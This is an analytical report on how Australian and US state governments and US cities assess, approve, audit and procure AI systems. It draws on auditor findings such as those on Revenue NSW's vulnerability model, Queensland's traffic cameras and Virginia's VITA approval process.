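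Review is weaker in Queensland. The Queensland Audit Office found in 2025 that the state had no central oversight body for AI, unlike some other jurisdictions. When an agency trials AI, an accountable officer within the agency is responsible for the trial and its risks. Guidance for these trials suggests external review of high-risk ones, but no standing committee exists to provide it. The Queensland Government's *FAIRA framework* does help agencies find expertise by matching areas of risk with officials and laws, such as the State Archivist and the Public Records Act for public records. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports that the state's AI cameras for detecting driving offences had operated since 2021 without a full ethical risk assessment.

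Western Australia's framework, introduced in 2024, resembles the older NSW system. Agencies must assess their own AI projects, and those with a large budget or substantial remaining risk go to an advisory board. In 2025 Victoria and South Australia relied mainly on guidance about generative AI, which leaves both the assessment and the decision with the agency. It is easy to misjudge whether such documents are mandatory or advisory, and SafeAI-Aus' *State & Territory AI Resources (Government & Statutory Bodies)* tells readers to confirm this for each item before relying on it.

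How much residents can see depends largely on the agency. Digital NSW's *AI Assessment Framework Guidance* (2024) recommends regular public reports on the performance of high-risk or customer-facing systems and any incidents involving them. But an agency keeps the completed assessment in its own records, and Gliddon does not list publication among the Operational Policy's main requirements. Service NSW (2026), which handles licences and other everyday transactions, has published a statement that lists regular testing for accuracy and bias among its practices, though residents would learn more from the test results.

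The Queensland Fire Department's *AI transparency statement* (2026) follows a federal policy that does not apply to the department. It discloses that staff use QChat, the state government's AI assistant, for office work and that the department does not use AI for automated decisions. This is useful, but agencies that volunteer a statement may well have less to hide than those that do not publish one.

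### What the national framework adds

The 2024 national framework for AI assurance gives the states shared principles and practical advice, but it creates no body to assess or review their systems. The NSW auditor notes that the framework is not mandatory for the state's public sector.

The national framework influences states through the rules they write for themselves. The NSW Government says it aligned the new assessment with the framework, and Queensland's FAIRA LITE form directs agencies to comply with the framework when a trial is too risky for the lighter process. In the Australian Capital Territory, the self-governing territory around Canberra, the ACT Government's *Draft ACT AI Policy and Assurance Framework* aims, among other things, to align with national commitments and other jurisdictions.

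The most useful addition for NSW may be an explicit principle on reliability. The state's earlier ethics policy had five principles: community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, accountability, and transparency. The Operational Policy replaced them with the eight national AI Ethics Principles, on which the 2024 framework is based. The national principles include reliability and safety, and contestability, which means people can challenge an outcome. Agencies could already have treated a wrong answer as a failure of community benefit under the old policy, but a principle that names reliability is harder to overlook.

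### Is 15 minutes enough?

The Office for AI argues that effort should be proportionate to risk. Ward says the need for expert input was a barrier for low-risk uses, and that the new version of the process keeps the depth of the old one but applies it only when a team needs it. CSIRO adds that the old process often involved specialists too early, which took them away from more important assessments.

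Cutting each assessment from 40 hours to 15 minutes would reduce the time needed to assess 100 simple office tools from 4,000 hours, more than two years of one person's work, to 25 hours. The government's announcement gives a more cautious figure of under 30 minutes, and both estimates may leave out the time a team spends finding out what its vendor does with the data. Even if each assessment took two hours, the case for the change would be strong. Staff who face a long form for a meeting summariser also have a reason to use it without telling anyone.

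The scoring also removes a source of inconsistency, since two teams that give the same answers now get the same rating. CSIRO tested the logic on more than 2,400 use cases and reports that it consistently identified the high-risk ones. But only 20 of these were reference cases, which were known high-, medium- and low-risk uses for checking that the framework gave the right rating. CSIRO helped build the system it tested, and its account does not cover whether different officials would describe the same chatbot in the same way.

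This matters because agencies still answer the questions themselves. The government's announcement contrasts the new framework with "subjective self-assessments", yet Digital NSW's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* still calls it a self-assessment framework. The team behind the flood-grant chatbot might sincerely describe it as a source of general information, although residents will treat its answers as a decision on whether they should apply, and that description could lower the rating. The new questions at least make such errors easier to catch. An outsider can check whether a chatbot handles health data or whether staff read its answers first, but would find it much harder to check a team's opinion that the overall risk is moderate.

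A more serious limitation is that the 16 questions don't test the system. A chatbot that wrongly turned away one eligible family in three would get the same rating as one with the same purpose, users and design that was nearly always right. This is reasonable for a tool used only to decide how much scrutiny a system needs, as long as that scrutiny includes an accuracy test. The government says the framework can call for bias testing, but its published, non-exhaustive list of safeguards for the example chatbot covers privacy, security, law and accessibility. A chatbot could satisfy everything on that list and still give wrong advice about who qualifies.

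CSIRO explains that the designers avoided questions about whether a team has used a particular safeguard, to keep the assessment focused on underlying risks. Agencies can also run the assessment at the concept stage, when there is nothing to test. Neither reason applies just before launch, when the agency has a working chatbot that its grants staff could test.

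## What have auditors found in Australian state agencies?

State auditors have found that Australian agencies often adopt AI before they have proper ways to check it. But the auditors have produced little evidence of their own on whether the systems work. An auditor-general is an independent official who examines a state's agencies and reports to its parliament. The auditors-general of New South Wales and Queensland have published detailed findings on AI since 2025, and South Australia's has surveyed agencies.

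The broadest evidence comes from the annual review of internal controls that the Audit Office of NSW published in August 2026. The review covers 26 of the state's largest agencies and deals mostly with grants, consultants, purchasing cards and cyber security. For the chapter on AI, the auditors chose 10 agencies that used AI most or stood to gain most from it. They also examined 15 AI projects, five of them worth more than A$5 million. These 10 agencies have had more reason than most to set up controls, so controls in the rest of the state may be weaker than the results suggest.

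### Registers, assessments and contracts

All 10 agencies kept an AI register, but four of the registers listed only systems that had gone through the state's AI assessment framework, so no one could use them to find systems that had skipped the assessment.

Agencies had applied the framework to 13 of the 15 projects. The other two were already running when the framework came in. NSW did not require agencies to go back and assess such systems, although its current guidance tells them to apply the framework throughout a system's life. The auditors want agencies to complete all required assessments by 30 June 2027. The figure of 13 out of 15 may overstate how widely agencies apply the framework, because if the auditors drew any projects from the four partial registers, those were certain to have an assessment.

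Four projects had no cyber security risk assessment, which is a fairly standard check. At least two of them had gone through the framework, since only two projects had not. Such omissions may become rarer because the new version of the framework can make the assessment mandatory.

The auditors then checked whether each agency had considered the particular risks of AI in its wider governance. All 10 had made someone accountable for AI, eight had considered training, and seven reported regularly to senior managers or governance bodies. But only five had considered AI in their risk management, four in their IT policies, and one in procurement. IT policies would normally contain the rules on testing a system before and after launch.

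The agencies therefore did best on things they could achieve by appointing an official or running a course, and worst on those most likely to produce evidence about a particular system. The procurement result is especially worrying because, as the auditors note, vendors are adding AI to products that agencies already use. An agency with an old contract may acquire a new AI system without the right to see how the vendor tested it. But an agency can negotiate good terms for one project without a general policy, as Transport for NSW did on privacy for its seatbelt cameras.

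Most of the 10 agencies did not track their AI costs centrally either. This is mainly a budgeting problem, since vendors increasingly charge by usage, but spending records would also be a good way to find unregistered tools.

### What changed in a year

The previous review, from late 2025, counted 357 AI tools, some still in pilots, at 21 of the 26 agencies, according to iTnews' *NSW auditor*. Fifteen of the 21 agencies reported keeping an inventory, but fewer than half had a formal AI policy or had built AI into their existing frameworks. The auditors recommended that agencies do both.

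In 2026 all 10 agencies had a register and five had an AI policy. This may not be an improvement in registers, because the 10 agencies could all have come from the 15 that already had one. Progress on policies is even harder to see, because half of a group chosen for heavy AI use or high potential had one, compared with fewer than half of all agencies using AI a year earlier. Some agencies without a policy relied on the state's ethics policy. The auditors considered this insufficient because each agency also needs its own rules on who reviews a new use and where staff report misuse.

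The Audit Office of NSW concludes that governance is not keeping pace with adoption. That is plausible, but the 2026 review has no new count of AI tools to compare with the 357, so it doesn't measure how quickly adoption is growing.

The state's Office for AI told the auditors that the July 2026 Operational Policy would help with some of the problems they had raised. The claim is most convincing for registers, because the policy requires agencies to register every AI use case and the four partial registers would not comply. A binding rule may also work better than the auditors' 2025 recommendation on inventories. The policy's other main requirements are an accountable official, which all 10 agencies already had in some form, and governance arrangements. An agency could meet both without changing how it tests AI or what it asks of vendors. The policy took effect too late for the review to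 show whether it helps.

### Revenue NSW's vulnerability model

The most informative audit finding concerns one model at Revenue NSW, which collects fines, taxes and debts for the state. The agency can issue garnishee orders, which require a bank or employer to hand over a debtor's money. According to *Revenue NSW*, the NSW Ombudsman's report on the garnishee process, the agency has used technology since 2016 to issue large numbers of these orders every day.

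iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk* reports that in 2021 the Ombudsman found the agency had unlawfully used an automated debt recovery system to issue orders without human oversight. Some orders emptied the bank accounts of people whose only income was welfare payments. Revenue NSW added a human review step, but IDM's *NSW Automated Debt Recovery System Failed Legal Standards* reports that the process remained defective from March 2019 to March 2022, partly because the reviewers lacked a clear and complete basis for their decisions.

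Another of the agency's remedies was a machine learning model that uses personal data to predict who is likely to be vulnerable, so that staff can take them out of the queue for garnishee orders. The agency's hardship policy gives mental illness, homelessness and serious addiction as examples of vulnerability. A predictive model like this is easier to test than a generative chatbot, because testers can compare each prediction with what they know about the person.

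The model's score can affect more than a case's place in the queue, although it does not decide the case by itself. The agency's rules for writing off debts that are uneconomic to pursue list a customer with a score above 35% as one example of a vulnerable customer.

The Audit Office of NSW's *Revenue NSW's administration of hardship assistance* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy in the agency's own tests fell from 97% in July 2021 to 83% in April 2025. Revenue NSW tested the model regularly and reported changes to an internal technical group, but it had never set a target for accuracy, so staff had no agreed point at which to retrain the model or stop using it.

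The fall may have happened because debtors' circumstances changed, or because the agency changed the model or how it was tested, rather than because the model got worse. Each explanation would call for a different response. The auditors also found gaps in the demographic data used to detect vulnerability.

Even with a target, overall accuracy would be a poor measure for this task. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 debtors are vulnerable. A model that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate. A model with 83% accuracy would make 170 mistakes. If it missed 10 vulnerable people and wrongly flagged 160 others, that might be a good result, since the main downside would be delays in collecting some debts. But if it missed all 100 vulnerable people and wrongly flagged 70 others, it would be useless. A sensible target would limit the share of vulnerable people that the model misses.

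The agency also did not test the model against the judgements of its own staff, or of the agencies that issue fines or work with vulnerable people. Without that baseline, 83% could be better or worse than an experienced official would achieve.

Revenue NSW told the auditors that good performance in hardship assistance is hard to define because the outcomes can't always be quantified. That is a fair point about whether the assistance improves people's lives, but the agency was already measuring the model's accuracy and could have decided how much error to accept. Revenue NSW also pointed out that the model dates from 2018, before the state had formal AI ethics requirements. The agency carried out an ethics assessment in 2021 and had no duty to repeat it. In 2024 it commissioned a review of its AI governance on its own initiative, and a steering committee followed in July 2025.

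The gaps are unlikely to be due to unfamiliarity with the ethics requirements, because Revenue NSW is a division of the Department of Customer Service, which established those requirements in 2020. The auditors gave the department until October 2026 to ensure every AI tool used for fines and debts had a current risk assessment and documented expectations for accuracy.

### Queensland's cameras and chatbot

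For its 2025 report, the Queensland Audit Office examined two systems at the state's Department of Transport and Main Roads: the camera system for detecting phone and seatbelt offences, and QChat, the generative AI assistant for state employees. The auditors concluded that the department was not effectively identifying and managing some ethical risks of either system, but they found much more evidence about the cameras.

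In 2024 the camera system made 208.4 million assessments and passed 2.7 million to human reviewers at the vendor. The reviewers sent about 137,000 possible offences to the state's revenue office, which issued 114,000 fines, some of which it later withdrew. People therefore rejected the great majority of the AI's detections. This high rejection rate is partly deliberate, because sending reviewers many images lets them check more of the AI's work while its accuracy improves. The department also audits the results weekly, and its contract with the vendor includes accuracy targets. As with the NSW cameras, the figures show how often people disagree with the AI but not how many offences it misses.

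The auditors published nothing similar for QChat, which staff use to summarise documents, draft text and analyse policy. Between February 2024 and June 2025, QChat had 18,950 users and 383,000 conversations, of which 72,000 came from the transport department. The report lists inaccurate or misleading answers among QChat's risks but gives no error rate. There would be a record of a wrong summary only if the person who asked for it noticed the mistake and recorded it.

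The department responsible for customer services built QChat on a Microsoft service. It tests and updates the system and maintains central safeguards against harmful content. The transport department relied mainly on those safeguards. It had no policy or oversight arrangements of its own for QChat, and few of its staff had taken the generative AI training. It had a dashboard that summarised how staff were using QChat, but it did not use the dashboard for monitoring. It also had not written any "entity prompts", which are standing instructions that an agency can use to give QChat current information about its work and so reduce outdated answers.

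The customer services department held data on potentially unsafe QChat conversations but had not shared it with the agencies whose staff were having them. As a result, the transport department could not see the best available evidence of misuse, even though it was responsible for how its staff used QChat. The same problem could arise wherever a central office supplies one AI tool to many agencies.

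The departments accepted the recommendations addressed to them. The transport department noted that both systems were in use before the state's AI governance policy took effect in September 2024. It promised to assess both with FAIRA by the end of 2025 and to start monitoring QChat once it received the safety data. Queensland Treasury replied that it already required a FAIRA before introducing any AI product. The system's business owner completes the assessment and the chief information officer endorses it, so Treasury relies on self-assessment much as NSW agencies do.

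The transport department's point about timing was reasonable at first, but the policy had been in force for a year by the time the auditors reported. Revenue NSW and the agencies behind the two unassessed NSW projects were in a similar position. Governments tend to write AI rules for the approval of new projects, which leaves out existing systems, the ones that have had the most time to change since anyone examined them.

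### The other states

The Audit Office of South Australia surveyed 23 large agencies in July 2025. Its report, *Using artificial intelligence*, found that most were at an early stage of using AI, with pilots, productivity tools and AI features in commercial software. Most were taking part in a government-wide trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Most had central guidance on AI, and many had set up a governance committee or were forming one.

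Most agencies did not yet use AI for their core decisions, but some planned to delegate "meaningful decision-making" to it in the near term. These plans are the most important result because human review was the main safeguard the agencies described. The survey summary doesn't identify the agencies or decisions involved, and its findings rest largely on what agencies told the auditor. The survey is useful for deciding where to send auditors next, but weak evidence that any of the safeguards work.

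The Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Using artificial intelligence in the public sector* describes an audit planned for 2028–29 on whether agencies help their staff use AI responsibly. The office's separate listing, *Use of generative artificial intelligence in the Victorian public sector*, gives 2027–28 for an audit of compliance with the state's generative AI rules, and may be an earlier version of the same plan. Either way, the state's 2024 guidance will be at least about three years old before auditors check whether agencies follow it.

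Western Australia's and Tasmania's auditors do not appear to have published a dedicated AI audit, but Western Australia's has examined the systems that AI tools depend on. iTnews' *Poor WA gov M365 security led to $71k theft* describes an audit of Microsoft 365 at seven state entities, which linked weak security settings to an invoice fraud and a leak of children's data. Such settings matter more when an AI assistant can search an agency's files. IDM's *WA Local Governments Lag on Cyber, Audit Warns* (2026) reports that 60% of the IT control weaknesses auditors found at 68 local governments in 2025 were left over from earlier years. Councils that are slow to fix known IT faults may be just as slow to fix problems with AI. In Tasmania, the summary of the Tasmanian Audit Office's *Auditor-General’s Report on the Financial Statements of State Entities 2025-26, Volume 1* (2026) covers agencies'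 control frameworks but does not mention AI.

### What a controls audit can establish

Most of this work is controls auditing, in which auditors check whether an agency has the rules, records and responsible officials it should have, and sometimes whether staff follow the rules. These audits are good at finding what is missing. Auditors can examine internal documents and interview staff, which residents can't do, and an agency can hardly dispute a finding that it has no risk assessment. Audit reports also go to parliament, and in Queensland a parliamentary committee held a hearing on the AI audit about a month after its release, according to the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025).

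Controls auditing is much weaker evidence that a system is safe. The NSW count of 13 projects with an assessment does not distinguish thoughtful assessments from rushed ones. An agency could do well on every measure in the 2026 NSW review even if its flood-grant chatbot told eligible families not to apply. The Queensland Audit Office acknowledges a similar limit, saying that it assessed how well agencies managed the risks of the two systems but not whether the systems were ethical.

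Auditors have good reasons to work this way. Agencies are responsible for testing their own systems, and an auditor's test could be out of date as soon as a vendor replaced the underlying model. A working control, such as the weekly camera audits in Queensland, produces evidence all year.

Auditors also have limited money. The Audit Office of NSW's *Audit Work Plan 2026–2029* (2026) puts the office's funding for performance audits at about nine cents for every $1,000 of the general government budget. The Revenue NSW audit cost an estimated $527,000, and AI was only part of it, so auditors could not examine 357 tools in that depth. Skills may be another constraint, as South Australia's auditor acknowledges that AI's complexity makes it hard to audit. The NSW office has a partnership with Data61, part of CSIRO, but iTnews' *Audit Office of NSW and Data61 explore AI for gov auditing* describes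 the partnership mainly as a way to use AI in auditing, with better supervision of AI systems as a possible further benefit.

Auditors can learn more about accuracy without running their own tests. At Revenue NSW, they asked for the agency's existing results, its target and any comparison with human judgement. They could have asked for the same information about each of the 15 projects in the 2026 review, and asked how many wrong answers would have stopped the launch. Some agencies would probably have had no answer, and parliament would have learned more from that than from a count of registers.

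The next NSW audit may go further. The Audit Office plans a performance audit in 2026–27 of how selected agencies use AI. It will examine whether the agencies monitor their systems and achieve the intended "business and service delivery outcomes". How much it shows about the systems' accuracy will depend on which outcomes the auditors examine.

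## How do US states review their own AI, and what have watchdogs found?

State agencies in Virginia need approval from central officials before they can use most AI systems. Those officials have more power than the AI Review Committee in New South Wales, where an agency can launch a system despite the committee's objections. Virginia's approval process dates from 2024, and the legislature's auditors have reported on it twice. They found that some agencies had bypassed it, that its rules were unclear and that it lacked guidance on assessing risk. California reviews AI mainly when an agency buys it. New York's auditors found the state's central oversight of AI inadequate.

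### How a Virginia agency gets approval

Virginia's AI review process grew out of Executive Order 30, which Governor Glenn Youngkin signed in January 2024. The order gave the work to the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA), which supplies computers, networks and security to 65 executive branch agencies and oversees their technology purchases.

VITA's *Registering AI tech* (2024), a guide for agency staff, sets out the original steps. An agency's information security officer entered the use case in the state's AI register by filling in 16 fields, such as the system's purpose, algorithm and data sets. The agency's IT representative then saved the entry as a PDF, uploaded it to a second program and asked for approval. If the agency head approved the request, VITA reviewed it, the state's chief information officer made a recommendation, and the cabinet secretary responsible for the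 agency decided by email. VITA can also deny a request, according to its *AI frequently asked questions (FAQ)*.

VITA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Utilization Policy* (2026), revised in June, keeps a similar review sequence but names the Secretary of Administration as the last reviewer. The manager responsible for a system must evaluate its fairness, public benefit, human oversight, risks, data handling, costs and vendor warranties. The manager must consider whether the vendor does, or should, guarantee that the output is reliable, but none of the criteria requires the agency to measure reliability itself.

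The order of the steps makes such a measurement difficult. VITA advises agencies to get approval before they pay for a separate screening of the vendor's security, finances and contract terms. This is sensible because it saves an agency the cost of screening if its idea is refused. But it means that VITA and the secretary are approving a plan, often before the agency has a product to test.

Before launch, the agency must review the results of any tests the vendor has run and work with the vendor to fix problems. If the vendor has never tested its chatbot for accuracy, the policy doesn't require the agency to run its own test or report the results back to VITA.

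### The impact assessment form

The state's Office of Data Governance and Analytics (ODGA) asks agencies harder questions in a form called the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. An agency should complete it before buying or building any AI system that processes personal information, and before launching one that makes or informs decisions about individuals. The system's owner leads the assessment, working with the agency's data governance, IT and security officials and people who know the service. The agency's lawyers also take part if the system is high-risk or "external", meaning that it analyses data about individual residents or businesses, makes decisions about them or gives them output directly.

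The form covers accuracy much better than VITA's approval criteria do. The agency lists its targets for overall accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate, and how often it will test each one. Revenue NSW had no such targets for its vulnerability model.

These measures suit a model that sorts people into groups. A chatbot writes free text, so an agency using one would first have to decide which answers count as wrong, and the form doesn't explain how to do that. Each agency also chooses its own targets, so one that accepted one wrong answer in four could fill in the form as completely as one that accepted one in a hundred, although the officials who have to sign it could object.

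Near the end, the agency rates the system as low, medium or high risk and justifies its choice. New South Wales calculates the rating from a team's answers, whereas Virginia relies on the team's judgement. Virginia's definitions also mix risk with safeguards, since they list "strong safeguards in place" as a feature of a low-risk system. A team could therefore lower its rating by crediting itself for safeguards, a problem New South Wales tried to fix by rating inherent risk.

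The invented flood-grant chatbot would be hard to assign to a risk level. A medium-risk system informs decisions but doesn't make them, while a high-risk one makes or "heavily influences" decisions about people's rights, benefits or opportunities. Officials would still decide every application, so a team could choose medium in good faith. But a family the chatbot turns away may never apply, which is a good reason to choose high.

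The choice of risk level affects how often the agency must reassess a system after launch. A high-risk system needs a new assessment every year. A medium-risk system that the agency doesn't consider critical to its operations could go three years without one, unless something significant changes. The form lists new data sources and a change of vendor among the reasons for an earlier update, but not a new model from the same vendor.

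The form also lists 12 conditions that prohibit deployment. Some are easy to apply, such as the ban on using facial recognition to track people. Another, "Uses copyrighted training", appears to be missing a word. If the word is "data", the rule would exclude nearly every commercial language model, probably including the one behind Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which VITA itself has made available to all executive branch agencies.

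The ban on "black box" AI is more important and almost as hard to interpret. VITA's policy bars agencies from using a system in any decision or approval if nobody can explain its logic. A strict reading would keep large language models out of benefit decisions, because even their developers can't fully explain why a model produced a particular answer. But ODGA's form lets a team choose a middle option, "partially explainable", and attaches no consequence to that answer. A cautious agency might therefore abandon a useful tool that a less cautious one would label partially explainable and keep using.

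### What the legislature's auditors found in 2025

The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) evaluates state agencies for Virginia's legislature. JLARC's November briefing, *Overview on the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) and AI* (2025), reported that the register held more than 180 use cases and that VITA had approved over 90 of them. The approved uses included transcripts of hearings at the Virginia Racing Commission, monitoring and security in prisons, and a chatbot to help people navigate VITA's website.

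The register was out of date and incomplete. Agencies didn't regularly update the status of their use cases, so legislators could not rely on the register to tell which unapproved systems were still proposals and which were already running. Some agencies were unsure what to enter. Others had not reported use cases at all, and so had not gone through the approval process.

That last finding is the most serious, because VITA can't refuse a system it doesn't know exists. JLARC could not say whether the missing systems met the state's standards. It also warned that the finding came from a few interviews, which didn't show how widespread the problem was. Still, the interviews show that the process had gaps, so 180 is a poor estimate of how many AI systems Virginia uses.

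The registration process was partly at fault. Agencies complained that the register used several poorly coordinated computer systems, and they wanted clearer guidance and more chances to learn from one another. Virginia Mercury's *Virginia’s artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows* (2025) reported that different VITA teams had given different answers to the same question. An agency that gets two answers about whether to register a tool may well act on the easier one. VITA said it was simplifying the register, clarifying which use cases belonged in it, and setting up an AI resource team to make its advice more consistent.

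Virginia was not unusually far behind other states. In a 2024 survey of state chief information officers that JLARC cited, 61% of states had an AI register and 67% had policies on responsible use and security. Georgia and Texas, which organise their technology services similarly to Virginia, were centralising AI oversight and creating a secure environment for developing and testing AI. A shared environment like this could improve accuracy more than a better register would, if someone also writes the test questions and marks the AI's answers.

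### Why the rules were still unclear in 2026

VITA's revised policy of June 2026 responded to some of this. A new section on governance requires agencies to keep their register entries complete and current, and to monitor each system's quality, effectiveness and technical performance. VITA tells agencies that AI systems already in use have no general exemption, which is clearer than the position in New South Wales, where two older projects had not been assessed.

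The revision did not satisfy the auditors. In October 2026 JLARC reported on a longer study of AI, in which legislators had asked it to identify options for "continuing rigorous oversight". The commission found unclear rules and no guidance on risk assessment (Mirshahi, 2026, *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*). Palmer (2026), in *JLARC report*, described a need for "major risk-based criteria and timely updates". The report also called for more expertise (Dickens, 2026, *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI’s use within state government*). Many other states are short of staff for AI oversight too, according to NASCIO's survey, as reported by StateScoop.

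The state's own documents confirm the finding that its rules are unclear. VITA's FAQ gives conflicting answers on whether an official needs approval to use a free chatbot to summarise a public report. One answer requires registration and approval for any official use of AI, including free tools. Another exempts internal work such as summarising public information, as long as it involves no state or personal data and doesn't guide official actions.

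The rules for AI features inside ordinary office software are just as confusing. The policy exempts AI "embedded within standard commercial software products" from approval. The FAQ repeats the exemption for some products, but also says that the exemption doesn't cover systems in live use and that agencies must register embedded AI. A broad exemption would allow many new AI features without review, while a narrow one could overwhelm VITA with requests about spelling and search tools.

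The documents also conflict on who must sign. VITA's policy ends the process with the Secretary of Administration. ODGA's form always requires a signature from the agency's own cabinet secretariat, but the Secretary of Administration's is optional. In the FAQ, the agency head signs every request and a secretary signs only for external systems. The FAQ labels the original two-program registration route as deprecated, but elsewhere instructs agencies to use both programs and document the system in a third.

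The finding on risk assessment is a little harder to interpret, because ODGA's form does define three levels of risk. The form is undated, so it may have appeared too late for JLARC to consider. But VITA's policy requires yearly audits of "high-risk" systems without defining the term or mentioning the form, so an official who read only the policy would have to guess which systems needed an audit.

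Even with a clear definition, a chatbot that protects residents' data but gives them the wrong deadline could meet all of the policy's audit requirements. Agencies carry out the yearly audits themselves and send the results to VITA and the Secretary of Administration. The audits must verify that the system uses no more data than it needs, that the agency has proper records of consent and access, and that the agency answers people's requests about their data. The policy also requires regular bias audits for systems that handle data on children, benefits, health or criminal justice.

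JLARC wants the state to use AI as well as control it. It identified reducing errors in administering food assistance as one opportunity (Scott, 2026, *JLARC*). This would be a demanding first test of better rules. A tool that finds caseworkers' mistakes could help a family get the right payment, but one that wrongly flags a correct claim could delay money the family needs for food. To decide whether the tool was an improvement, the agency would need to know how often it misses mistakes and how often it flags correct claims, and compare both rates with those of its caseworkers.

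Virginia is likely to pass new legislation. Kutner (2026), in *Delegate*, reported that Cliff Hayes, a member of the House of Delegates, said the state would regulate AI in 2027. A new law may not fix VITA's process, because JLARC's study also covered the private sector and legislators could concentrate on companies. The General Assembly has separately ordered a study of independent organisations that could verify AI systems. VITA could resolve many of the contradictions sooner by publishing one list of what agencies must register and who must sign.

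### California's purchases and its missing systems

California focuses more on the purchase. Under the state's 2024 guidelines for buying generative AI, an agency's chief information officer assesses a product's risk before the agency signs a contract. If the risk is moderate or high, the agency must consult the state's Department of Technology. Bidders must disclose any generative AI in their products, which helps when the AI is incidental to the agency's reason for buying. Disclosure at the time of sale helps less if the vendor adds a chatbot in a later update.

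In 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order directing state officials to recommend certifications in which AI vendors would attest to their safeguards against harms such as illegal content, biased output and civil rights violations. A false attestation could give the state grounds to act against a vendor. But the evidence would come from the company that wants the contract, and a model can avoid all of those harms and still misstate who qualifies for unemployment benefits.

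California's yearly inventory of high-risk automated decision systems is supposed to cover systems already in use. The first report, in 2025, relied on agencies' own answers and listed none. The 2026 report listed six, including some that the Department of Technology had missed the first time, so the increase doesn't measure how quickly the state is adopting AI.

The legal definition of a high-risk system leaves agencies a lot of room for interpretation. It covers systems that assist or replace a human's discretionary decision when that decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on someone's access to housing, employment or health care. On a natural reading, "assist" includes producing a score that an official consults before deciding. But an agency that wanted to stay off the list could argue that its score only sets the order in which staff look at cases, or that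 the final decision involves no discretion.

Self-reporting makes this worse, because the people who interpret the definition would also have to answer questions about any system they report. The department could easily check their answers against the state's contracts and published accounts of AI use. Siegel Singh used public disclosures to challenge the empty list, so outsiders could find at least some of the omissions.

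### New York's audit, and who checks the approver

The New York State Comptroller, a separately elected official who audits state agencies, published an audit of AI governance in April 2025. It covered the state's central technology office and the four agencies responsible for older people, prisons, motor vehicles and transport. The auditors concluded that central guidance and oversight were inadequate. The technology office had issued an AI policy in January 2024, but the agencies needed more detailed guidance and training to carry it out. Virginia's auditors reached a similar conclusion 18 months later, even though Virginia has a much more elaborate approval process. This suggests that requiring more approvals does little to help officials who don't know what to look for.

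Of the three states, Virginia has the strongest power to refuse AI uses. VITA and a cabinet secretary can each stop a use case, but only if the agency submits it. California's rules make the buying agency mainly responsible for judging risk, with central advice on the riskier purchases. In New York, the auditors found that agencies had largely been left to work out what responsible use meant.

California does best on publication because it sends its inventory to the legislature every year, although the first edition could mislead readers. Virginia's register is generally available on request under the state's freedom of information law, but agencies can withhold details that would create a security risk. Residents also have to know enough to ask for it, and the entries they receive may be out of date.

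Virginia and New York each have a body that can examine the state's central technology office from outside. Virginia's General Assembly gave JLARC legal access to VITA's records, facilities and employees. This outside access is valuable because VITA approves its own AI projects, including its website chatbot, as well as other agencies' projects. JLARC can't order VITA to change anything, but it reports to the legislators who set VITA's budget and powers. In California, outsiders did some of this checking when they challenged the state's first inventory.

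None of these checks has produced an error rate for a public chatbot. The auditors in Virginia and New York examined rules, guidance and records, as auditors in Australia mostly did. JLARC has access to VITA's files, so it could ask for the accuracy targets and test results for a sample of the approved use cases. Both should already exist if agencies completed ODGA's form properly.

### Can the federal government override these rules?

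Federal efforts to override state AI laws have mostly left states' own use of AI alone. WTVR's *Virginia lawmakers study AI risks and potential new regulations* (2026), which covered the JLARC study, mentioned President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. It also called for a federal legislative proposal to replace state AI laws, but exempted state governments' procurement and use of AI from that proposal.

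That exclusion applies only to the proposed legislation, so it doesn't rule out a lawsuit or a funding condition. Virginia's approval process would be an unlikely target because it governs what state agencies may use and places no general duty on AI companies. California's vendor certifications are more open to challenge, since a company might have to change a product for all its customers to win one state's business. But a state usually has more freedom to choose its suppliers than to regulate companies it doesn't buy from, and a vendor that dislikes the conditions can decline to bid.

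## How do US cities buy AI, and what do vendors tell them?

US cities get most of their AI from vendors, often without competitive bidding, and the vendors seldom disclose enough to show whether a product gives correct answers. Johnson, Silva and colleagues give the fullest account of how cities buy AI in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). Between December 2023 and June 2024, they interviewed 19 employees of seven cities, most of whom worked in IT and innovation departments. They also read the purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates they could obtain. All seven cities already used vendors' AI, and five had no capacity to build their own.

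The sample leans towards large cities, because the researchers started with their own contacts and asked them for introductions. Small cities probably find the work harder, since their employees in the study knew less about outside help and felt overwhelmed by the hype around generative AI. The cities were only starting to write AI rules, so some of what the researchers describe will have changed. The general purchasing laws are decades old and change more slowly.

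### How a full purchase works

In a full competitive purchase, city staff plan the project and publish a request for proposals, which describes what the city needs. Vendors reply, a committee scores the replies, and the city signs a contract with the winner before using the product. In some cities, the council must approve every contract.

One purchasing specialist showed the researchers how a committee of ten had scored an earlier IT purchase. Each member gave every vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, and the committee chose its top three vendors for a live demonstration. A demonstration is weak evidence of accuracy because the vendor can pick questions its product answers well.

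When a vendor kept its product behind a paywall, cities had to sign a contract before they could use it. They often did not renegotiate afterwards, and several employees came to regret the terms once problems appeared. One city struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), which advises governments on purchasing, recommends a paid pilot before full deployment and results on real-world data instead of controlled benchmarks. A pilot would let the city see the product working before it commits, but only if someone has prepared a test and the city can still decline full deployment.

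In many cities, the only other check was the IT department's standard review of new software. It covered security, ease of use, set-up and compatibility with the city's other systems, but not whether a chatbot's answers were right. One participant's team had recently bought a chatbot without considering hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. The risk of wrong answers never came up in the team's talks with the vendor.

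### Purchases that skip these steps

Cities set a cost threshold below which staff may buy something without a competitive tender, often with a government purchasing card. A procurement director told the researchers that thresholds help a city concentrate on its riskiest projects, with price as the measure of risk. Price is a poor measure of risk for AI. One of the seven cities ran a generative AI pilot for $5, and a chatbot on a cheap subscription can give a tenant the same wrong advice as one that cost a million dollars.

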